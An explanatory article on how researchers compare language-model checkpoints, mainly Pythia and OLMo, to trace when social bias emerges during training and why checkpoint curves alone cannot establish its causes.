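# Comparing a language model with its earlier versions to find out how social bias arises in training

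## What is compared when a model is compared with its earlier self?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random and which training adjusts step by step. Many developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at known points in training. Loading a checkpoint restores the model as it was at that point, so researchers can give it the same test as the finished model and see what changed in between.

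Social bias here means that a model systematically describes or treats people differently according to their gender, race, religion, nationality, age or other group membership, in a way that follows a familiar stereotype. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that most research on social bias looks at finished models. It is harder to find out when bias enters during training and what causes it. Researchers can study these questions using checkpoints, the intermediate copies of a model saved during training, but only for the few model families whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the training text.

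### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained its Olmo 3 model family in the stages that are now usual. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and are for the smaller of its two sizes, with 7 billion weights, unless another size is named.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. AI2 trained the model on about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), roughly three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and computer code. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. This objective does not distinguish facts from stereotypes. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, a model makes smaller errors by giving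 "she" the higher probability. The data recipe, which is the choice of sources, their proportions and the filters applied to them, is therefore an obvious possible cause when a model shows a bias.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens of selected web pages, mathematics, code, question-and-answer material and worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, usually falls during this stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a straight decline to zero for OLMo 2, the preceding family. Olmo 3 was then trained on a further 50 billion tokens to handle long documents. The result is the base model, the model before any fine-tuning stage. The division between the base model and fine-tuning is not clean, since about 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training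 tokens were already instructions with answers.

Three fine-tuning stages turn the base model into an assistant:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers to users' requests. The version of Olmo 3 for ordinary chat, called Instruct, had about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, some 110,000 of them on safety.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Olmo 3 Instruct had about 260,000 prompts of this kind. In many pairs the better answer came from a large model and the worse one from a small model.
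- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more probable. For general chat, where no program can check the answer, AI2 let another language model do the judging.

Comparing a model with its earlier versions requires knowing which checkpoint each stage started from, because SFT does not always start from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from another fine-tuned model, Olmo 3 Think, which had already learned to write out long chains of reasoning. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares the base model with the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints and describes the SFT checkpoint as a direct continuation of the base model. If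 Ettinger and colleagues' account applies to that checkpoint, the comparison between the base model and the SFT checkpoint spans two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, and the differences cannot be attributed to the Instruct data alone.

### What a checkpoint holds, and what a rerun needs

A researcher needs only the weights to test an old checkpoint, but much more to repeat a stretch of training from it, perhaps with one thing changed. AI2 published four files with each checkpoint of the first OLMo model: the settings of the run, the weights, the optimizer state and the training state.

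The optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of the weights. The common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight *w*. One follows the recent gradients *g* (the direction and size of the correction that each batch of text calls for), the other their squares. Without some small corrections, the rule at step *t* is:

*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

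*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*m*ₜ / (√*v*ₜ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older values fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next value of a weight depends on *m* and *v* as well as on its current value. A researcher who restarts from the weights alone has to begin with both averages at zero, so the new run will drift from the old one even without the change under test. Losing the position in the learning-rate schedule causes the same problem.

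The order of the data also matters. A model trains on text in batches, and AI2 published a file for the first OLMo that records which sequences went into each batch. Researchers can use it to print the exact text the model trained on between two checkpoints, or to feed the model that text again. The code matters too, and the data files don't always show how. Walsh and colleagues added a check to the OLMo 2 training program that detects long repetitive sequences as they load and leaves them out of the error calculation. A program without this check would use the same files but train on text that the original run left out.

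Much of what remains depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model three times, each time with the data in a different order, and averaged the three results. The training pages of AI2's *OLMo* list the seeds (42, 42069 and 666) and the checkpoints of each run. The three runs share a starting point and a pool of text, so any difference in bias between the resulting models is due to chance. AI2 released the averaged model as the base model, and its weights did not occur at any point in a training run.

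### What developers release

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was the first set of models designed for this kind of study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on each of two versions of the same corpus. Within each version, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. They saved each model at the start, at ten points within the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model. Their paper, *Pythia*, lists far fewer for other suites at the time, with 8 per model for BLOOM, 2 for OPT, and only the final one for GPT-2.

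| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 | Ordinary open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checkpoints along the way | 154 per model | Thousands across the family | All intermediate checkpoints | Usually none | None |
| Pretraining text | Yes, with a script that rebuilds each batch | Yes | Yes, as a reconstruction | No | No |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
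| Fine-tuning stages | None | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Often only the finished assistant | Only the finished assistant |

The entries need some qualification. The Pythia weights in the format that most people download are not enough to restart training exactly, but *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an independent survey of the files, found that many optimizer files are now public in a second format. Olmo 3's published pretraining text is a reconstruction of what AI2 sampled during the run, though Ettinger and colleagues state that it includes every token the model trained on. AI2 describes the OLMo 2 checkpoints as coming at least every 1,000 steps, but Yahia and colleagues found only six before step 30,000 in the main run of the model with 1 billion weights. To study early training in more detail, they used a supplementary set, which AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early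 Training Checkpoints* describes.

Pythia's training also stops at pretraining and uses 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number used for Olmo 3. The OLMo families are closer to current practice, but their training histories are more complicated.

An ordinary open-weight model gives a researcher little to compare. Walsh and colleagues call such weights the final artifacts of a long development process, and the company usually keeps most of what came before them. The makers of Qwen 2.5 declined to say exactly how many tokens each size was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model, so nobody outside the company can measure what its fine-tuning did. With a closed model, an outsider can usually only send a prompt and read the reply.

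### How researchers measure social bias

The simplest measure uses matched sentence pairs, the format of the benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. For example, Yahia and colleagues pair "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent" instead of "lazy". In many CrowS-Pairs items, the trait stays fixed and the group changes. The model does not have to answer anything, because the researcher calculates the probability it gives each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. Since these products are tiny, researchers use their logarithms.

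The stereotype score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped version comes out as more probable; 50% means no preference on average. Here are five invented pairs with invented values:

| Sentence (stereotyped / other) | Log-probability, stereotyped | Log-probability, other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| My grandfather finds computers confusing / easy | −24.1 | −25.3 | +1.2 |
| The girl was best at drawing / physics | −22.6 | −24.6 | +2.0 |
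| The French waiter was rude / friendly | −19.8 | −19.5 | −0.3 |
| The footballer was dim / clever | −21.0 | −21.4 | +0.4 |
| The accountant was dull / funny | −20.7 | −20.9 | +0.2 |

Four of the five differences are positive, so the score is 4/5, or 80%. Each positive difference counts equally, whatever its size. In the first pair the stereotyped sentence is about 3.3 times as probable as the other (e to the power 1.2), and in the last only about 1.2 times. If the last difference fell from +0.2 to −0.1 at a later checkpoint and the others stayed the same, the score would drop to 60%. If instead the second difference fell from +2.0 to +0.5, a much larger change, the score would still be 80%. The mean difference reflects the size of these changes, falling from 0.70 to 0.64 in the first case and to 0.40 in the second. Yahia and colleagues use the share of positive differences to follow bias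 through training, and a mean difference, adjusted for sentence length, when they look inside the model.

WinoBias measures bias as the gap in a model's accuracy between pronouns that fit a gender stereotype and pronouns that contradict it. For example, in a sentence in the style of WinoBias, "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had bandaged the cut", "she" refers to the nurse. In the twin sentence, "he" replaces "she" and still refers to the nurse, but the stereotype now suggests the carpenter. A model that resolves 90% of the stereotyped sentences correctly and 70% of their twins has a gap of 20 points.

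BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions in which one option amounts to "unknown". An invented example is "A 24-year-old and a 78-year-old came to the evening class on spreadsheets. Who had trouble keeping up?" There is not enough information to tell, so the only correct choice is "cannot be determined". If a model picks that option in 70 of 100 such questions, the older person in 24 and the younger in 6, then 24 of its 30 unfounded guesses follow the stereotype. BBQ also has versions in which an extra sentence gives the answer, to test whether a model follows the stereotype even when the evidence contradicts it.

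Free text about an invented person comes closest to ordinary use. Gadhia and colleagues asked Olmo 3 to write a short account of the life of a person with a given occupation and level of education, such as a scientist with a university degree. The prompt did not state the person's gender. They gave the base model, which has had no dedicated training as an assistant, the opening of a story to continue. They collected 20 stories per prompt at each of four settings of randomness, and a second model labelled the main character as male, female or neither. If 14 of 20 stories were about a woman and 6 about a man, the female share would be 70%, which one can compare with the share of women in that occupation in United States labour statistics. On stories where the gender was known in advance, the second model labelled it correctly 90.5% of the time.

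Sentence pairs can be used on any checkpoint, however early, because they require only the model's probabilities. BBQ in its usual form requires a model that can already answer questions. A change in the score may not mean a change in the bias.

### Across time, across data, across fine-tuning stages

Researchers make three kinds of comparison with these materials. One, called observational tracing, is across time. Researchers run the same test on successive checkpoints of a single training run, without intervening in the training, and plot the results to see when the score changed.

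Another comparison is between models trained on different data, ideally with everything else kept the same. Yahia and colleagues compare 25 models, each with 1 billion weights and its own data recipe. A counterfactual run goes further by repeating a training run with one deliberate change. Because full runs are expensive, Biderman and colleagues started from late Pythia checkpoints and repeated only the last 7% and the last 21% of training, with most masculine pronouns in the text switched to feminine ones. The optimizer state and the data order are useful for this kind of partial retraining.

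The comparison across fine-tuning stages is between the base model and the versions trained from it with SFT, DPO and RLVR. It resembles the comparison across time, except that the training objective changes between stages along with the training text, and the same prompt may no longer be a fair test of both models. Some researchers therefore fine-tune several base models on each of several datasets to see whether a bias varies with the base model or with the fine-tuning data.

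## When during training does social bias appear?

More than half of the rise in the CrowS-Pairs stereotype score happens within the first ten billion tokens of pretraining in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the two models with the most detailed published scores. This score is an average over many test sentences, and scores for single words and small groups of sentences are less steady. One measure of gender bias changes only in the second half of a run.

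### Two early studies

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) built an early timeline by training an LSTM on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and carries a running memory. They trained it three times with different seeds, for 40 epochs (passes through all the text) each, and saved extra checkpoints in the first epoch, when the model changed fastest.

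They first examined the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. At each checkpoint they trained a simple classifier to separate male words from female ones, using pairs such as "son" and "daughter". Its accuracy was about 85% after one epoch and 93% after three. Much of this information became concentrated in a single position in the list, and a classifier using only that position was about 90% accurate after four epochs.

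Van der Wal and colleagues measured bias in two ways, and the first measure kept growing for many epochs after the second had stopped. For the first, they drew an axis from female to male through the embeddings and recorded where 54 occupation words fell on it. The occupations moved apart fastest in the first half of the first epoch, then more slowly, and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. The second measure used whole sentences, comparing the model's internal state for "A janitor is playing the guitar" with its state for the same sentence about a man and about a woman. This score jumped within the first few batches, varied widely during the first epoch, and then stayed at about 0.3 for the remaining 39 epochs.

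Some words acquired a bias sooner than others. "Nurse" leaned female earlier than "receptionist", although both leaned strongly by the end. This may be because "nurse" occurs 783 times in the corpus and "receptionist" only 66 times. At first, word frequency was the best predictor of an occupation's bias. Later that link weakened, and the correlation between an occupation's bias and its share of women in the United States rose to about 0.4.

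*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) found a less regular pattern in BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn by filling in blanked-out words. For each of 923 professions, the study gave the models a sentence such as "___ is a nurse" and calculated a score by dividing the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". It used 29 checkpoints from each of five BERT runs and 62 from one RoBERTa run.

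The scores kept changing long after the model's error had levelled off. Tang and Jiang calculated each profession's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of its score divided by the mean) over the second half of RoBERTa's training, and the values ranged from 0.21 to 0.95. If a profession had a mean score of 4 and a coefficient of 0.5, its standard deviation would be 2, so "he" might be twice as probable as "she" at one checkpoint and six times as probable at another. Scores for professions that were rare in books fluctuated about as much as scores for common ones. The five BERT runs also gave different scores for individual professions.

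Part of this may come from the formula. If "he" stays at 80% while "she" drops from 4% to 2%, the ratio doubles from 20 to 40, although the probability of "she" has fallen by only two percentage points.

### The first thousand steps

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small Pythia models again with new seeds. Together with the original runs, this gave ten runs for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They tested gender in three ways:

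- Gender agreement, from the BLiMP benchmark, is a test of grammar. A model should find "Mary hurt herself" more probable than "Mary hurt himself".
- Simple Co-occurrence Bias gives the model a short opening, such as "The plumber was a", and compares the probabilities of male and female words.
- The gender items of CrowS-Pairs cover a wider range of stereotypes.

The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, or roughly 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. In the same interval, they shifted suddenly to a strong preference for male words. The CrowS-Pairs gender score rose at about the same time, but less sharply. It also varied a good deal between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias.

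The sudden preference for male words may reflect how common those words are rather than a stereotype about plumbers. Earlier research cited in the *PolyPythias* paper found that language models at first rely on how common each word is and only gradually use context. If "man" is more common than "woman" in the training text, a model at that stage would favour "man" after almost any occupation. A stereotype in the usual sense requires the model to treat plumbers and nurses differently.

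### The rise and the plateau

The largest study, by Yahia and colleagues, scored 92 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, 61 of OLMo 2 7B, 122 of OLMo 2 13B and 40 of Pythia 1B. They used a revised CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs and a part of StereoSet with 2,106. They define the acquisition of bias as the stretch of pretraining in which the bias score rises most sharply. For OLMo 2 1B, they place it within the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8% of pretraining. Afterwards the overall score stays roughly level, and fine-tuning changes it little.

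Their CrowS-Pairs scores for individual checkpoints give a finer picture. In both models a step is about 2.1 million tokens.

| Step | Tokens so far | OLMo 2 1B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.1% | 43.6% |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| 130,000 | 273 billion | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| End of pretraining | 4 trillion (OLMo 2), 300 billion (Pythia) | 59.7% | 55.9% |

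The OLMo 2 scores for steps 1,000 to 5,000 come from the supplementary early run, which started from the same weights as the main run. The score rose by almost 10 points between those steps, which cover about 0.2% of the full run. It rose by less than 2 points over the last 1.8 million steps of pretraining. Differences of a point mean little here, because the two runs themselves differed by that much at step 10,000, where the main run scored 54.9% and the supplementary run 55.9%.

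Tokens are a better measure of when a bias appears than percentages of a run, because runs differ in length. OLMo 2's first 130,000 steps are a small part of its pretraining, but they cover nearly as much text as all of Pythia's. As a percentage of the run, a bias that took 200 billion tokens to form would look early in OLMo 2 and late in Pythia.

At step 0 a model has random weights and no stereotypes, but its score can still differ from 50% because the two sentences in a pair differ in their words and often in length. For religion, the untrained OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of pairs. By the end of pretraining the figure was 43%, still below 50% but 22 points higher. The change since step 0 is therefore more informative than the point at which a score crosses 50%.

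Yahia and colleagues describe bias as emerging alongside general language ability. They compare the model's bias score on CrowS-Pairs with its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The correlation between the two was 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B's main run and 0.90 over all 40. But the bias score levelled off sooner. By step 10,000, the model had made about 65% of its total rise on CrowS-Pairs and only 35% of its gain on LAMBADA. Its score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was still close to guessing at 25.5% and later reached 37.0%.

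A much smaller model showed the same order. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a BERT-like model on 100 million words. They averaged its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores and found that bias rose early and then stabilised, while performance improved more gradually. When describing a later experiment, however, they refer to steady growth of bias in this same baseline model. They take the early rise as a sign that bias comes from stereotypes and imbalances in the training text, though timing alone cannot show this.

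### Does the bias match the training text?

Yahia and colleagues also tested whether a model's preferences follow how often words appear together in its own training text. They used a sample of OLMo 2's web training text and the text from Pythia's first 10,000 training steps, which is about 21 billion tokens.

The first step is to measure how strongly two words are associated. Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often each occurs at all. For a word *u* that names the group and a word *v* that names the trait, they calculate:

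PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ (*c*₄₀(*u*, *v*) + 1) × *M* / ((*c*(*u*) + 1) × (*c*(*v*) + 1)) ]

Here *M* is the number of words in the sample, *c*(*u*) and *c*(*v*) are the counts of the two words, and *c*₄₀(*u*, *v*) is the number of times *u* occurs within 40 words of *v*. Adding 1 to the counts avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

Take the pair "My grandfather finds computers confusing / easy", with invented counts from a sample of a billion words in which "grandfather" occurs 50,000 times:

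| Trait word | Occurrences | Near "grandfather" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| confusing | 10,000 | 160 | log₂ 320 ≈ 8.3 |
| easy | 200,000 | 1,600 | log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 |

"Confusing" is more strongly associated with "grandfather" than "easy" is. "Easy" occurs near "grandfather" ten times as often, but it is twenty times as common overall. The second step is to subtract the PMI of the anti-stereotyped word ("easy") from that of the stereotyped word ("confusing"). The result here is +1, which means that "confusing" is twice as closely tied to "grandfather" as "easy" is, allowing for how common the two words are. The subtraction also removes an offset of about 6.3 (log₂ 80), the PMI that even unrelated words would have with a window of 40 words on either side.

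The third step tests whether the pairs with a large PMI difference are also the pairs in which the model favours the stereotype. Models give lower probabilities to rare words and long sentences regardless of their meaning, which could distort a simple correlation. Yahia and colleagues therefore use a partial rank correlation that controls for how common the shared words are, the difference and the sum of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length.

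They replace every value with its rank among all the pairs, counting up from the lowest. One regression then predicts the rank of the PMI difference from the ranks of the four controls, and another predicts the rank of the model's preference from the same controls. Suppose the regressions predict that a pair will rank 700th for PMI difference and 850th for model preference, but it ranks 900th and 1,000th. It exceeds the predictions by 200 and 150 places. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between these two differences across all the pairs. It is positive when pairs that exceed the prediction on one measure tend to exceed it on the other.

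There was no positive correlation at step 0. From step 2,000 onwards, after about 4 billion tokens, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks and in both models. In OLMo 2 1B, it rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. In the released base models, it was also positive for most individual types of bias.

At step 2,000, OLMo 2 1B was still a very poor language model. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was about 700, compared with about 5 at the end of pretraining. Its CrowS-Pairs score was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. The correlation can appear this early because it depends on the particular pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, while the overall score depends only on how many such pairs there are.

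A model plausibly learns simple associations between words first. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) followed the features inside a model across snapshots of its training and found that more complex patterns emerged later than most others, but they did not study bias. The LSTM study also used PMI. About halfway through the first epoch, the difference between an occupation's association with male words and its association with female words became a better predictor of its bias than either association alone.

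A co-occurrence count is a crude summary of a text, because a sentence that mocks the idea that grandfathers find computers confusing raises the count as much as one that asserts it.

### Where the timelines differ

All the studies that followed training from the start found large changes early on, and those that averaged over many sentence pairs mostly found a plateau afterwards. Tang and Jiang reported fluctuations instead, which may be because they looked at one profession at a time. Scores on small groups of items also fluctuate in OLMo 2 1B. After step 130,000, its score on the 72 CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance ranged from 60% to 71%, while its overall score stayed between 57% and 61%. Model type is a less likely explanation, since Trhlik and colleagues' model was BERT-like, as Tang and Jiang's was, and its average score levelled off.

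Gender, the most studied bias, is also a poor guide to the others. OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score rose by more than 20 points for age, disability, religion and socioeconomic status, but by only 8 for gender. In Pythia 1B, the gender score was 57.8% before training, 61.6% at step 1,000 and 58.4% at the end. With 320 gender items, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so these figures do not show a lasting rise.

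Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) found the clearest exception to the early timeline when they tested Pythia 6.9B in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*. They turned WinoBias sentences into questions about the gender of the person in a given occupation, with the options "male", "female" and "not specified". They then measured how far the model was from giving all the probability to the correct option. For roughly the first 80,000 of 143,000 steps, the model did about equally well whether the correct answer was "male" or "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident when the answer was "male". On their scale, the gap between the two cases grew from 0.05 at about step 80,000 to 0.73 at the end of training. An all-or-nothing score, which records only whether the model prefers the stereotyped answer, hardly changed over the same period.

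Model size may partly explain the late change. Patel and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B put more probability on "male" and "female" than Pythia 160M did when the sentence gave no information about gender. But size alone is unlikely to explain it, because Yahia and colleagues saw the early rise in OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The test is a more likely reason. A model can favour one sentence of a pair using word associations alone. To answer Patel and colleagues' questions, it has to work out which person a pronoun refers to and choose from a list of options, and a bias that depends on those abilities cannot appear before the model has them.

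## Why does a curve across checkpoints not show the cause?

A curve of bias scores across checkpoints shows how the scores changed during one training run. To say what caused the bias, a researcher has to know what the scores would have been if one thing in training had been different. The checkpoints can't show this because they all come from the same run.

### The effect of a change in the data

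Write Y(*d*, *s*, *t*) for the bias score at step *t* of a run with data *d* and seed *s*. Everything else about the run, such as the size of the model and the learning-rate schedule, stays fixed. If *d*′ is the same data with one deliberate change, the effect of that change at step *t* is:

Effect(*t*) = average over seeds *s* of [Y(*d*′, *s*, *t*) − Y(*d*, *s*, *t*)]

A checkpoint curve gives a different quantity:

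Y(*d*, *s*, *t*₂) − Y(*d*, *s*, *t*₁)

A curve across checkpoints shows how a score changes over a single run, but measuring the effect of some training data requires comparing runs with and without it at the same step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's stereotype score rises from 50% at step 1,000 to 58% at step 100,000, and its developer suspects that jokes about old people on web forums caused the rise. In a second run without the jokes, the score rises from 50% to 57% over the same steps, so the jokes account for 1 point of the 8-point rise. The original curve would look the same whether they accounted for all of the rise or none of it.

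Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, apply the same reasoning to memorisation, which they define as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. They distinguish this effect in a single training run from its average over many seeds and data orders. Someone choosing a data recipe for future models needs the average, but explaining why a released model is biased requires the effect in that model's own run, which may differ from the average in size or even direction.

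### What else changes between two checkpoints

A later checkpoint has seen more text, although the mixture usually stays about the same until mid-training because developers shuffle the data.

The learning rate changes too. In many runs it stays constant for most of training and then falls towards zero. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a run of this kind in which the model's error began to drop much faster as soon as the learning rate started to fall. *MiniLingua* (2025) reports a similar drop for a small European model in the last 10% of pretraining, when its developers lowered the learning rate and raised the share of high-quality text at the same time. The paper attributes the drop to the better text, but the curve alone does not show how much each change contributed.

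Walsh and colleagues ran a comparison for OLMo 2 that partly shows the cause. They started several runs from the same checkpoint and trained each on a different selection of text, for 50 billion more tokens, while lowering the learning rate to zero.

| | Average on general multiple-choice tasks | Score on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 69.6 | 28.5 |
| Same text mixture as in pretraining | 74.0 | 27.0 |
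| Selected web pages and mathematics | 75.7 | 52.0 |

On the general tasks, 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained required no change in the data mixture, but the whole gain on mathematics depended on the new text. A bias score could follow either pattern, so a change in bias during mid-training is not by itself evidence about the mid-training data.

The learning rate also affects how much of a text the model retains. Lesci and colleagues found that when the Pythia models finished their first pass through the data, they had memorized the texts from the end of that pass best. The researchers suggest that later updates, made at a lower learning rate, overwrite less of what the model has just learned. The same stereotyped document might therefore affect the model more near the end of a run than in the middle.

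General language ability grows over the same period. The close correlation between bias and language ability in OLMo 2 1B is weak evidence that one depends on the other, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then flatten out will correlate strongly across checkpoints. Abilities can also jump for no apparent reason. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese-English model with 1.9 billion weights, describes a rise from about 26% to 33% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between 1 trillion and 1.2 trillion tokens. The text mixture had not changed, the learning rate had not yet begun to fall, and the developers could not explain the jump. If they had introduced new text at 1 trillion tokens, they would probably have attributed the jump to it.

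Finally, a model's ability to answer the test questions changes during training. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly preferred particular answer letters on BBQ during pretraining. The stereotyped answers are spread about evenly over the three positions, so a model that always picks "A" gets a bias score near zero, whatever associations it has learned. If it later starts to choose based on the content of the options, its score can rise without any change in those associations.

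### Dividing a fall between two causes

Suppose that a model's stereotype score is 60% at the end of pretraining and 56% after mid-training, which switched the data and lowered the learning rate together. To find out which change was responsible, a researcher goes back to the last pretraining checkpoint and trains four models from it for the same number of steps. All the numbers here are invented:

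| | Learning rate stays constant | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Mid-training data | 59.0% | 56.0% |

The top-left model received neither change and still scores 60%, so extra training alone did nothing. (If it had ended at 59%, one point of the fall would have come simply from training for longer.) Changing only the data lowers the score by 1 point, and changing only the learning rate lowers it by 1.5 points. Together they lower it by 4, which is 1.5 more than the sum of the separate effects. This extra part is the interaction:

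56.0 − 59.0 − 58.5 + 60.0 = −1.5

The new data lower the score by 1 point at a constant learning rate and by 2.5 points at a falling one. Because of this interaction, no single number measures how much of the fall is due to the data. Splitting the interaction equally would assign 1.75 points to the data and 2.25 to the learning rate, but that split is only a convention.

Interactions like this occur in mid-training, at least for general performance. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compared saving a fixed amount of mathematical text for the end of this stage with starting it earlier and mixing it with web text. The model had 630 million weights and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. Mixing led to a lower final error on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but saving the mathematics for the end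 was better when the learning rate stayed constant.

The Index model's developers ran a two-by-two experiment. They compared a learning rate that fell gradually throughout training with one that stayed constant until the last 10%, each with and without extra curated text in that last 10%. The curated text helped when the learning rate had stayed constant, but slightly lowered the average benchmark score when it had fallen gradually. A researcher who had tested only one schedule would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

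### Why co-occurrence fits several explanations

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models acquire stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together. If so, we would expect the correlation they found between co-occurrence and bias. The model's bias cannot have caused the co-occurrences, since the text existed before the model did. But other explanations predict the same correlation.

A model might learn the stereotype that grandfathers find computers confusing directly from passages that contain both "grandfather" and "confusing". It might instead learn it mostly from passages that contain neither word, such as a story about a pensioner who rings a helpdesk because the screen is blank. Writers who hold the stereotype produce both kinds of passage, so the number of passages with both words would correlate with the bias even if those passages contributed little to it. The passages with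 both words might also come largely from joke forums, and the model might pick up the stereotype from the forums' general tone.

The statistical controls that Yahia and colleagues used do not distinguish between these explanations, but changing the training text could. If the first explanation is right, separating the two words wherever they occur together should weaken the bias considerably. If the second is right, separating them should make little difference. If the third is right, removing the forums should reduce the bias more than editing individual sentences.

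More than one explanation can be right at once. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) count a property of the data as a cause if changing it in a controlled way measurably changes the model's behaviour. There can be other causes, and the behaviour may persist when the property is removed. They tested this on facts by replacing documents in which, for example, "Paris" and "France" both occurred. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed at least 30 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Moving such documents earlier in training made the models learn more facts sooner, though not all of them. Co-occurrence was therefore a cause of learning, but it was not the only cause and was not sufficient by itself.

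Because bias stayed stable after pretraining, Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes to pretraining. Their curves support only the narrower claim that AI2's fine-tuning left the overall score almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on data chosen to counter stereotypes might have a different result.

### The argument for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research pays too much attention to finished models. They compare this to leaving a film's mistakes to be fixed in post-production. One example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied but did not change the model's associations.

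Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, intervening when a run is heading towards an undesirable result, and designing a training procedure that reliably gives the desired result. By this standard, they consider fairness research well behind research on memorisation. Fairness research "remains largely diagnostic", they write, because researchers measure bias after training and try out corrections, but cannot say which change to the data would produce a given result. For example, a developer might want an image model to show women in each occupation as often as they appear in United States labour statistics. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that achieves this.

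The charge is largely fair, and it also applies to most studies that follow bias across checkpoints, because they repeat the same diagnosis at each one. Studying training does not by itself reveal causes. Biderman and colleagues describe two ways to study it, following a run step by step and varying the training conditions between runs. Only the second measures an effect in the sense defined above. The claim that gender-bias research had yet to build on model suites such as Pythia was overstated, because Nadkarni and colleagues had already adapted Pythia's pronoun-swapping experiment to OLMo 2.

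Biderman and colleagues also answer the view that AI does not need deeper theory as long as large experiments, benchmarks and later corrections keep improving the systems. They accept that this approach works, but say it gives little warning of failures and that a correction for one model may not work on the next. Another opposing view is that reducing harm cannot wait for a better understanding, because companies are already deploying these models. They agree that short-term corrections are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. They also blame reliance on these corrections for recurring problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

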